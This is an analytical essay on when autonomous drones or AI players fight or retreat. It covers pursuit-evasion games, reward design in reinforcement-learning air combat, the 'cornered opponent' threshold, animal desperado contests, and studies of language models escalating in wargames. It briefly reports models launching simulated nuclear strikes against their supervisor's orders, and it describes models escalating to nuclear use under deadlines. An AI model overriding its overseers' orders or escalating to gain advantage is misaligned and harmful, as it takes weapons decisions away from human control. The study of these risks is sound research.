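An attacker's best route of retreat may pass through a position from which it would do better to attack. Fuchs and Khargonekar (2014) continued the work with a single attacker and a single defender in *An engage or retreat differential game with an escort region*. In *Optimal Constrained Retreat within the Turret Defense Differential Game*, Von Moll and Fuchs (2020) applied the idea to a fixed gun turret that can turn only slowly. The attacker wants to hit the turret while staying out of its line of fire. To retreat, it has to get past the gun to a line on the far side.

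The turret's best policy, if the attacker is leaving, is to hold its fire the whole way. But it shouldn't look elsewhere. In the example that Von Moll and Fuchs solve, the turret keeps turning after the attacker so that attacking never becomes cheaper than going on with the retreat. For part of the route the two costs are exactly equal, and if the turret's aim were any worse there, the attacker would do better to turn on it. They call this escorting the attacker. (They computed one path from one starting position, and had not yet mapped all the positions from which retreat is best.)

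A could do the same by following B to the line with its weapon aimed at B but not firing. But B's software may treat being tracked as the start of an attack, just as the southern navy might treat a radar lock. The turret game avoids this problem because the attacker knows that the gun is holding its fire.

In *Turret Lock-on in an Engage or Retreat Game* (Von Moll and Fuchs, 2021), the defender fires on an attacker it has locked on to, but withholds fire if the attacker is retreating. In either case, the attacker has an incentive to stay out of the turret's line of sight. A drone that is really retreating may therefore swerve, and under the unforgiving rule, swerving could lose it safe passage.

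These games show that a machine can be programmed to defend something without trying to destroy whatever threatens it. So far the results exist only on paper and in small simulations, and they assume perfect information and simplified movement. *Engage or Retreat Differential Game with N-Targets and Distributed Defensive Assets* (Fuchs, Von Moll and Casbeer, 2021) extended the games to several fixed targets, again limiting the retreat path to keep the attacker from manoeuvring into an advantage.

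### Aggression as a product of the reward

Engineers who can't solve a game mathematically often let software learn to play it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in a simulator, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy towards actions that earned more. The reward corresponds to the payoff in Isaacs's theory, so if engineers leave out a benefit, such as getting home without a fight, the program won't learn to seek it.

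DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning program, from the small American company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none. The program relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, in which the two aircraft fly straight at each other. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to make these attacks because of the risk of collision. The program also always had exact data on its opponent's position, which is a large advantage in such an attack.

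The training rule protects two lives and two expensive aircraft, none of which exist in a simulator. A collision there carries only the penalty that the designers set, so it would be a mistake to call the program reckless. The pilot had followed the rule for years and the program had never learned it, so part of the difference between them was in what each had been trained to preserve.

In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force began flying AI software in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023, the software flew practice dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within about 600 metres of each other. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The flights show that software can fly aggressive manoeuvres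 within safety limits, but not whether it would leave a fight, because the exercise required it to fight.

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues trained teams of simulated F-16s and A-4s, which are older and slower. Each aircraft has three flying policies with separate rewards. One attacks, one manoeuvres into position behind an enemy, and one defends by keeping its distance. A "commander" policy chooses among them.

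The commander chose to attack 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the size of the battle and the training method, and to defend only 4–7% of the time. It spent the rest manoeuvring for position. Its teams won at least 80% of their battles, so they may have had little need to defend, but the reward also gave them little reason to. The commander earns 1 to 5 points for a kill, with more for a kill from behind. It loses 5 points if its aircraft is destroyed or leaves the map, so the penalty for flying away from the battle altogether is the same as for being shot down.

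A simplified duel shows the effect. Suppose a kill scores 5 points, a loss scores −5, and the chance of winning is p. An attack then scores 5p − 5(1 − p) on average, or 10p − 5. Staying on the map but out of reach scores 0, so attacking is better when p is above 50%. Leaving the map scores −5, so attacking is better than leaving at any chance above zero. If the engineers instead gave 2 points for a safe return home, the program should attack only when p is above 70%, even though the aircraft and its skill are the same.

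The training algorithm also affects how often the commander attacks. In battles of three against three, with the same reward, it attacked 76% of the time under one algorithm and 56% under another. The two versions won almost equally often, at 90% and 88%, so the less aggressive one apparently gave up very little by spending more time on positioning.

The scoring also favours a decisive result. A battle counts as a win only if every opponent is destroyed, and as a draw if both sides have survivors when time runs out. With the time limit used in training, the larger battles mostly ended in draws, so Selmonaj and colleagues made the evaluation ten times longer. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it means that a battle in which both teams kept apart and survived would count as inconclusive, even though two governments might welcome that outcome.

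Engineers can also make a program too cautious to be useful. In the preprint *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained 25 simulated drones to reach a defended target. The first version of the reward penalised them for being within the defences' detection range and gave them nothing for completing the mission. The drones learned to hover at a safe distance until time ran out, and further training did not help. Jiang then penalised only time spent within lethal range and gave partial credit for each drone at the target. The best of the learned policies succeeded in 35–62% of runs in one set of experiments and 71–89% in another. The improvement can't all be attributed to the new reward, because Jiang also told the drones where the target was and lowered the number that had to arrive together.

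The next step could be to let a commander adjust the swarm's caution before each mission. Jiang tried this with a policy that takes weights for mission progress, survival, enemy losses, time and risk. When the weights prioritised survival, the swarm kept 81% of its drones, compared with 80% under balanced weights, and it did not complete the mission under either setting. Jiang attributes this to slow learning and too little training, which may well be right, but a navy could not yet rely on a control for caution that hardly changes the swarm's behaviour.

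Jiang also trained the opposing side on the negative of the drones' reward because this made the game easier to solve, and lists this as a limitation. This choice builds Isaacs's zero-sum assumption into the training. If A were trained this way, every kilometre B flew towards safety would count as a loss for A, even if the northern government only wanted B to go home.

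## The cornered or damaged opponent

An agent's yield value is what it expects to keep if it stops fighting, whether by retreat, surrender or standing down. A cornered opponent is one whose yield value has fallen so low that fighting on is its best choice even at poor odds. A pursuer that counts every kilometre B flies towards safety as a loss will try to cut B off from home, which removes B's best reason not to fight.

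### When fighting on is the best choice

Suppose an agent gets W if it fights and wins, L if it fights and loses, and Y if it yields. If its chance of winning is p, fighting is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average, which is more than Y when

p > (Y − L) / (W − L)

Suppose winning (W) is worth 10 to B and losing (L) is worth 0. If B has a clear route home, not fighting (Y) might be worth 6, so B should fight only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If A has blocked the route and B can only ditch in the sea for the southern navy to recover, Y might be 1, and B should fight if its chance is above 10%. With a 30% chance of winning, B would go home in the first case and open fire in the second, even though its weapons and program are the same in both.

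A weak opponent has a low p and a losing one has a falling p, but neither is necessarily cornered. B can be hopelessly outmatched and still go home without a fight, or it can be undamaged and well armed but cornered because it lacks the fuel to get back. Anger raises W. If an angry southern commander values hurting the north so much that W rises from 10 to 20, the threshold at Y = 6 falls from 60% to 30%. An apology from the north might calm the commander, but it would not enable a cornered drone to get home.

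The threshold also depends on L, the value of defeat. If B is cheap and the south loses little when A shoots it down, L might be 5, and with Y still at 6 the threshold is only 20%. B then fights at poor odds even though it has a good way out, because losing is hardly worse than leaving. If W is lower than Y, leaving is better for B even when it is certain to win.

Distrust can corner B even when nothing blocks its escape, because yield value is what an agent *expects* to keep. If B's software estimates an 80% chance that A will shoot a retreating drone, a way home worth 6 has an expected value of only 1.2, and the threshold drops to 12%.

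A low yield value also creates pressure to use weapons before losing them. Altmann and Sauer's two waiting swarms face an extreme form of this pressure. Suppose B wins 40% of the time if it shoots first but only 5% of the time if A does. If B's yield value is 6, it should still leave. If its yield value is 1, it should shoot at once, because its chance of winning after A's shot would be below the 10% threshold for fighting. The advantage of shooting first can make B fight only if its yield value is below 4.

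### Surrounded armies and dangerous animals

In *The Art of War*, Sun Tzŭ advises, "When you surround an army, leave an outlet free." The commentator Tu Mu explains that the outlet is a trick. An enemy who believes he has a road to safety will not fight with "the courage of despair", and can then be crushed more easily on the road. The treatise also advises a general to put his own troops where they have no escape, because they will fight hardest there. This deliberately lowers their yield value, and Tu Mu suggests doing it by burning the boats and bridges after crossing a border.

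The commentary illustrates the danger with a small Chinese force that a much larger Khitan army surrounded in a desert in 945. The wells ran dry and the men squeezed moisture out of mud. Their general decided that death was better than captivity and led a cavalry charge during a sandstorm, which hid how few they were, and they broke through. The sandstorm may explain much of this success, and people tend to retell the desperate charges that succeeded. Being cornered makes soldiers willing to accept bad odds, and perhaps makes them fight harder, but they may still have no chance of winning. The commentary also describes an army trapped in a mountain pass where courage could not help it.

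Biologists arrived at a similar idea without relying on courage. John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker argued in 1976 that animals could settle territorial disputes by a convention that the owner wins, as long as the cost of losing a fight exceeds the value of the territory. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that this cost depends on the convention. The cost of losing is the difference between an animal's prospects after losing a fight and its prospects after retreating. An intruder that retreats will probably never breed if only territory holders breed, territories last a long time, and vacant ones are rare. Death is then hardly worse than retreat, so the cost of losing is close to zero, and the intruder should attack even with a small chance of winning. Grafen called this the "desperado effect". In the notation used for B, Y has fallen almost to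 L.

So an owner can't keep such an intruder away by showing its own superior strength. The same applies to A's radar locks and warning shots, to the extent that they work by making B's chances look poor. At a yield value of 6, A only needs to convince B's software that B's chance is below 60%, but at a yield value of 1, A has to get that estimate below 10%.

Whether losers respect a convention depends on whether the same individuals always lose. If older animals always win, a young one can give way now and win when it is older. If larger animals always win and adult size is fixed, the smallest will never win and has no reason to respect the rule. Over the disputed strip, a convention that the patrolling drone stays and the intruder leaves may hold if each state is sometimes the patroller. If the southern drones are always the intruders, the southern navy loses every time and has much less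 reason to follow the convention.

Tests of the ownership convention have not settled much. In a well-known experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whichever male occupied a patch of sunlight won, but as Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, report, later observations of the same species did not bear this out. Kokko, Lopez-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) reviewed the wider literature and found it inconclusive, partly because many experiments can't separate an animal's motivation to fight from the outcome of the contest. (Grafen would not expect the effect in these butterflies anyway, since patches of sunlight come and go within hours.)

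The evidence on fatal fighting is stronger. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar argued in 1990 that such fights evolve when the present contest is worth a lot compared with the rest of an animal's life. For unrelated animals, the contest must be worth more than that future. Newly emerged honeybee queens, of which at most one can inherit the colony, fight to the death. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge from each fig. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* adds that fatal fighting is especially likely when competitors can't leave, as with *Steinernema* worms, which mature and breed inside a dead insect.

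This partly overturned an older explanation of why most animals fight with restraint. In 1973, Maynard Smith and George Price attributed it to the threat of retaliation, an idea Price seems to have taken from Cold War theories of deterrence. Fifty years later, Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's prospects beyond the fight matter more. If the same holds for machines, what B keeps by leaving may affect its behaviour more than how severely A is set to retaliate. But this evidence comes from fights between animals of the same species, whose behaviour evolved over many generations, so it supports the logic of the condition but doesn't show how any drone will behave.

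### Gambling for resurrection

A government can have a good way out of a war when its leader does not. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a leader who knows more about a conflict than the public does. Because people can't tell whether a decision was sensible when the leader made it, they judge it by the result. This deters reckless wars, but it also gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war that a well-informed public would stop, because the leader would lose office by stopping. Downs and Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection".

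Suppose a leader will stay in office only if the country gets at least half of what it is fighting over, and a settlement today would bring 30%. If the leader accepts it, removal is certain. A risky offensive with equal chances of bringing 60% or nothing also averages 30%, but the leader stays in office half the time. The leader might even prefer an offensive with a worse average, as long as it has some chance of bringing at least 50%.

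*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that this can happen even when the public is well informed. In its model, it is enough that supporters can't promise to keep a leader who does badly. Leaders then seek risk when the expected outcome is bad and avoid it when the expected outcome is good. The paper's main case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17, whose leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. One case chosen to illustrate a model is a weak test of it, but the German decision is hard to explain by ignorance of the risk.

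Something similar could happen on a much smaller scale in the dispute over the strip. Perhaps the southern state would be happy to get B back without photographs, but the admiral who sent it has promised the minister evidence of northern activity and expects to lose his post without it. The yield value is 6 for the state and 1 for the admiral. If he sets B's mission values, the drone will fight at odds that the state would refuse.

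### What damage changes

Damage lowers both B's chance of winning and its yield value, and these changes push in opposite directions. A lower chance of winning makes leaving more attractive, while a lower yield value makes it less so. With W = 10 and L = 0 as before, the result depends on where the hit lands:

| Damage to B | Chance of winning | Yield value | Fights above | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
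| None | 50% | 6 | 60% | Go home |
| Weapon | 5% | 6 | 60% | Go home |
| Engine | 20% | 1 | 10% | Fight |
| Weapon and engine | 5% | 1 | 10% | Yield |

A hit on the engine makes B weaker and more dangerous. With A 4 km behind, an undamaged B can escape from up to 15 km inside the line. If a fragment from a badly aimed warning shot slows B from 100 to 60 km/h, A closes the gap three times as fast, and B can escape only from within 3 km of the line. So a hit 10 km from the line lets A catch a drone that could otherwise have escaped.

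The last row of the table matters because people easily confuse a worn-out opponent with a desperate one. In the commentary on Sun Tzŭ, the general Huang-fu Sung faced a rebel army that had exhausted itself in a siege and begun to throw down its weapons. A colleague warned him not to pursue desperate men. Huang-fu Sung answered that these men were worn out, not desperate, and he attacked and routed them.

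A's operators would find this judgement difficult. They might see smoke and a loss of speed and reasonably conclude that B's chance of winning had fallen. They couldn't see B's yield value, which depends on its fuel, the state of its engine and the value its software assigns to ditching at sea. If they relied only on what they could see, they would tend to press B hardest when it had the least to gain by leaving.

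A drone with damaged sensors or radio may act as if it is cornered when it still has a way out. Suppose A has turned back and the northern operators are broadcasting an offer of safe passage. If B's rear camera and receiver no longer work, its software can detect neither the retreat nor the offer. It has to use the last good data or a default, and if the default assumes that A is still in pursuit, B will act accordingly. If the radio link is lost, the southern operators can't correct the mistake either, though the drone's lost-link behaviour may happen to bring it home.

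If B's main computer fails, a simpler backup may take over. The full program might distinguish between drones that are following, escorting or attacking, while a backup with a single working radar might have only a rule to fire on anything that comes within 1 km. Such a rule is easy to write and test, and it may be useful in a crowded battle. But it would reverse the effect of B's earlier programming just when A is most likely to come closer to inspect the damage. Engineers could just as easily write a backup that disables the weapon, though B would then be defenceless.

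Damage also makes B's movements harder to interpret. A drone with a jammed rudder may turn towards its pursuer, and Fuchs and Khargonekar's unforgiving defenders would treat the turn as treachery. A patient defender could be fooled by a healthy drone that flies erratically to look damaged. Sun Tzŭ warns against pursuing an enemy who pretends to flee.

### Machines without fear

Much of what ancient writers describe is psychological and doesn't apply to machines, which have no fear. For example, being in trouble doesn't make a drone's missile fly faster. But the condition for fighting on doesn't depend on fear. It requires only a program that compares outcomes, or one that has learned to act as if it did. In some wargames, AI models have escalated when a deadline meant defeat. A cornered machine can even fight harder, by using fuel and ammunition it would otherwise have saved for the journey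 home, or by ramming its opponent.

Having nothing to lose also makes an opponent dangerous. If going home scores no better than being shot down, Y equals L and the threshold is zero. This was true of Selmonaj and colleagues' commander at the edge of its map, although no pursuer had cornered it.

The advice to leave an exit does not apply to one-way attack drones such as the V2U, and many of the drones now used in Ukraine are of this kind. Unless such a drone can abort its attack, the defender can only destroy it, jam it if it has a link, or get out of its way.

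Commanders may also deliberately program last-ditch use, for example by ordering B to fire everything once it can no longer reach home. This could protect B by deterring A from cutting it off, but only if the northern navy knows about the order. Otherwise the order deters nobody, and an engine failure that strands B would trigger an attack. People who are cornered themselves, like the admiral who has to justify the mission, can also give new values to a drone whose original values were moderate.

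On the other hand, as some proponents of autonomous weapons hope, an expendable drone can wait for far better evidence before it shoots than a crew can. Suppose B turns towards A, and whoever shoots first will win. If A waits and B attacks, the north loses A, a harm of 1. If A shoots and B was only turning, the north has caused an incident, a harm of 20. A should hold its fire until the chance of an attack exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. For a crewed patrol boat, whose loss would be a harm of 60, the threshold is 20/80, or 25%.

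This advantage is probably the best argument for putting a machine on such a patrol. The advantage shrinks if A is protecting something other than itself. If A guards a crewed radar ship, waiting puts the ship at risk, and A's trade-off becomes much more like the patrol boat's.

A drone's low price also lowers its threshold for fighting, because it raises the value of defeat, as in the case where L was 5. An expendable drone therefore loses little by waiting or by joining a fight that it will probably lose, and which it does depends on the values its programmers put on victory and on an incident. If the southern state regards shooting down A as a diplomatic disaster, its engineers can set W below Y, and B should then go home however good its chances of winning are.

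An agent may give way even when it will die as a result. In the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, a colony that loses its queen raises a few replacements, all full sisters, and only one survives. The second-born usually gives way to the first without a fight, and the workers kill her. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, explain this with a model. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75, so if inheriting the colony is worth V to the second-born, her sister inheriting it is worth 0.75V to her. If the two are equally matched and one survives the fight, the second-born is equally likely to get V or 0.75V, an average of 0.875V. If both die, she gets nothing, so fighting is worse than giving way when the chance that both die is above one in seven.

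The second queen has no future, but her yield value is still high because something she benefits from survives. Cronin and Monnin acknowledge that the workers may be manipulating her. The model alone also doesn't explain well why second-born queens don't fight even when the first has lost a mandible. Cronin and Monnin think the conditions for such sacrifice are rare, but engineers have more freedom than evolution and can give B credit for an encounter that ends without an incident, even if B ends up in the sea. If that credit is 3, the threshold for a drone with no way home is 30% instead of zero.

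### The price of leaving an exit

The argument for leaving B an exit is that A can raise B's yield value while giving up little, whereas lowering B's chance of winning usually means using force. An exit works only if B's software can detect it and B's programmers expect it to stay open. Tu Mu's trick of attacking those who take the exit undermines that expectation. Ancient commanders used the trick repeatedly: Hannibal is supposed to have opened his ranks to the trapped Romans at Lake Trasimene and then cut them down as they fled. An army caught this way can't warn the next one, but a southern navy that loses a retreating drone can change the values in all its others by the evening. If A's side shoots half of the drones that turn for home, a way home worth 6 is worth only 3, and every southern drone should fight when its chance of winning is above 30%. King Pyrrhus of Epirus reportedly advised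 against pressing a fleeing enemy, so that the enemy would be more willing to withdraw another time.

B also needs time to leave. *Fight or Flight: Endogenous Timing in Conflicts* describes a game in which two players who don't know each other's strength can fight, flee or wait, and a player earns a bonus if the opponent flees without a battle. When that bonus is of intermediate size, the weaker and more loss-averse players should flee before the others attack, so waiting prevents some battles. An experiment with human players largely supported the predictions, but some players attacked when it wasn't to their advantage, which the paper calls "predatory fighting". A navy would want to make sure that A hadn't learned to do the same in training.

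The obvious drawback of letting an enemy escape is that it can return. Suppose A would beat a cornered B 80% of the time, and losing A would do the north 10 units of harm. The fight would then do the north 2 units of harm on average, plus the harm from the incident itself, which is the same whichever drone wins. In return, the north has an 80% chance of preventing the harm B would do on later flights. If the incident does 6 units of harm, cornering B is worthwhile only if that later harm exceeds 10 units, since 80% of 10 is 8. In open war, where one more clash adds no harm of its own, the threshold falls to 2.5 units. Leaving an exit therefore makes much more sense for a peacetime patrol than in a battle, unless the enemy is likely to take others down with it.

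Britain faced a choice of this kind in late 1916. According to Goemans and Fey, its leaders fully understood the danger from German submarines, but they would not offer terms that might have ended the war and removed Germany's need to gamble on them. The gamble brought the United States into the war, and Germany lost the following year. The refusal may well have been worth it for Britain, although it meant nearly two more years of fighting.

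## Experiments in which AI models play the opponents

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have had large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, play national leaders in written wargames. A model reads a description of a crisis, chooses an action and usually writes down its reasons. In most of these games the models escalated, sometimes to nuclear war. Researchers disagree about why, and how far the results apply to two drones at a sea boundary depends on the reason.

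### Early wargames

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had a language model play eight fictional nations at once. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack. According to the team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Stanford HAI, 2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly.

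In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues published a comparison of models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. With no nuclear options available, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. A 2025 experiment with 12 newer models gave results similar to Rivera's, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Models in that experiment launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

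Small changes to the setup can reduce escalation in such a game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera's calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They used Rivera's scoring, which runs from −2 for a peace initiative to 60 for a nuclear attack. When they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01, the average score fell from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model playing each nation to write privately about de-escalation before it acted cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

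Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security are premature. But even the calmer nations escalated over the 14 days, and the experiment didn't measure whether they achieved their goals. The prompt may simply have led them to let others win.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer and more detailed game, run at King's College London with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

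In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, so neither could react until the next turn. The models picked each action from 30 verbal descriptions. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models never saw the scores. A score of 0 means a side returns its forces to where they started, 125 means it announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, and 450 means it uses one for the first time.

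Any action at 125 or above also had a 5–15% chance of going wrong, in which case the game moved it one to three steps up the ladder and informed only the side responsible. These accidental escalations happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions suggested that the models consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation was unintended. Opponents took the accidents for aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character. It was still a reasonable guess, since no single move had more than a 15% chance of being an accident.

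Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. On the last turn of a contest over mining rights, it wrote that it was behind, that no turn remained in which to recover, and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It was a cornered opponent under the fight-or-yield condition, because yielding was worth no more than losing.

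The deadline raised GPT-5.2's average move from 78 to 200, close to the level at which the other models were already playing. Claude's rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell slightly, from 183 to 180. The opponents had also come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2. In two deadline games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of a major nuclear attack just before GPT-5.2 launched one.

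No model chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder, which ranged from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of moves. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, but only by attacking or threatening less.

### Two percentages that changed in the retelling

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies the 25% figure to cases in which an enemy used nuclear weapons, but Payne's 268 actions include announcements, deployments and tests. For actions at 450 and above, opponents backed down less often, in 18% of cases by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

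The most quoted result is that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games (20 of 21). Payne gives that figure twice, once for games in which both sides made at least a nuclear signal and once for games with tactical nuclear use. But the second count covers every action rated 450 or higher, including the two strategic threats at 850 and 950, which don't involve using a weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true share of games with nuclear use may be a little lower.

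The 95% figure also counts whole games, and a game is included if one side makes a single nuclear strike. Individually, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. Nuclear use was common in this tournament, but most individual moves were much milder, so the 95% figure can make it seem more constant than it was.

### How far the deadline explains the change

Twelve games is a very small sample. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread among them at random, a split at least this uneven between games with and without a deadline would occur about 6% of the time. The difference is largest against Claude. GPT-5.2 lost all three of their games without a deadline and none of the three with one.

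A bigger problem is that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them, which were about the confidence of allies or the rise and fall of great powers. Two of the four deadline scenarios more or less openly recommended nuclear weapons. In one, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in the other, a government facing destruction had to consider all options. The deadline scenario about mining rights contained no such hint, and GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 and 725 in its two games there, so the nuclear wording can't explain the whole change. But that scenario also gave everything to the side ahead at the deadline, which may matter as much as the deadline itself.

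Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in early rounds where nobody enforced the deadline. That would be a much cleaner test, but the tournament's list of games without a deadline includes none with this scenario.

The accidents also exaggerate the change. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) twice, both times because the accident mechanism raised its choice, once from 950 and once from 725. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of 1,000. If GPT-5.2's two chosen values replace the accidental ones, its median peak under a deadline drops from 900 to about 790, still far above 175. Each accident apparently came on the last turn of a game that GPT-5.2 won, so the accidents may have helped with two of its six wins.

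OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these may behave differently, as Payne warned.

### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, each turn moved territory towards the side that had escalated more, in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A side won when it led by five points. A game could also end when one side surrendered, when both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or at the turn limit. No game could end in a settlement, so a model that made a concession would have lost ground with no prospect of peace in return.

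Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring did not allow two moderate players to both do well. Refusing concessions would be more worrying in a game that did allow this.

The rules didn't force escalation, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached 850 within 16 turns, and GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 within 19. Each result comes from a single game, but together they fit the reaction model, in which the outcome depends on the pair of opponents.

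The finding that nuclear threats rarely deter opponents is also weaker than it looks, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves. They de-escalated after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. Players in this game may simply have de-escalated on about a quarter of turns, whatever their opponent had just done.

### Model, training text or game

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate and found that they didn't. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which the players chose their own goals and described their moves freely. In the first version, there were nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons,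 and the two sides ended the crisis without even a demonstration. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes.

League and Dawson suggest that models may escalate because of a game's objectives rather than any disposition of their own. They ran each version only a few times and don't name the model. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let players choose their own goals and gave them no menu of moves, and League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. But the third version apparently had no menu either, so the players didn't need one to reach nuclear war once Red had to win.

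Others blame the models' training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that this text is full of coercion and deterrence theory and contains relatively little about de-escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on both of the 2024 experiments, also suspects the training text. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," an American general famous for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons, but added that nobody really knows why. One of League and Dawson's examples supports the training-text explanation better than their own. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, their AI France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game.

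The most direct evidence on the effect of training text comes from changing the prompt's language. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision in the last round of a game between Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha, and if it recommends a launch, Alpha wins at once and Beta can't retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or morality. Alpha controls 10% of a resource and Beta 55% in the losing position, each controls 30% in the level position, and Alpha controls 55% and Beta 10% in the winning position. Touchent ran every combination 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the share of runs in which each of five models recommended a launch, in English and then in Japanese.

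| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

In English, Opus behaved almost exactly like a cornered player, launching only when every other move meant defeat. If a win is worth 10, a draw 5 and a loss 0, its choices fit a penalty of between 5 and 10 for launching, which is worth accepting to avoid a loss but not to avoid a draw. Haiku doesn't fit this pattern, since it launched less often when losing than when level. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when Alpha was about to win anyway.

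Touchent also varied the language of the prompt and the language of the model's reasoning separately. With Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English about an English prompt, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese about the same prompt. It launched in 80% of runs with a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, and in 7% when both were Japanese. Touchent's explanation is that Japanese has many words that recall the atomic bombings, and that reasoning in Japanese brings moral language with it. Moral words also went with fewer launches in the English answers, where Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs in which it used them and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't.

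The rules, the objective and the model were the same in all these runs, so the game can't explain the difference. But the training text alone can't explain it either, because five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Claude Opus wrote the translations, which may also have introduced differences. Sonnet launched in only 40% of the English runs when it had no instruction about how to reason. Telling it to do all its analysis in English more than doubled that rate, an effect nobody had predicted from the training text.

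Models escalate much less when they face no opponent and have no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 short scenarios, each independent of the others. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models had five options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers, and both of those models are Chinese. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

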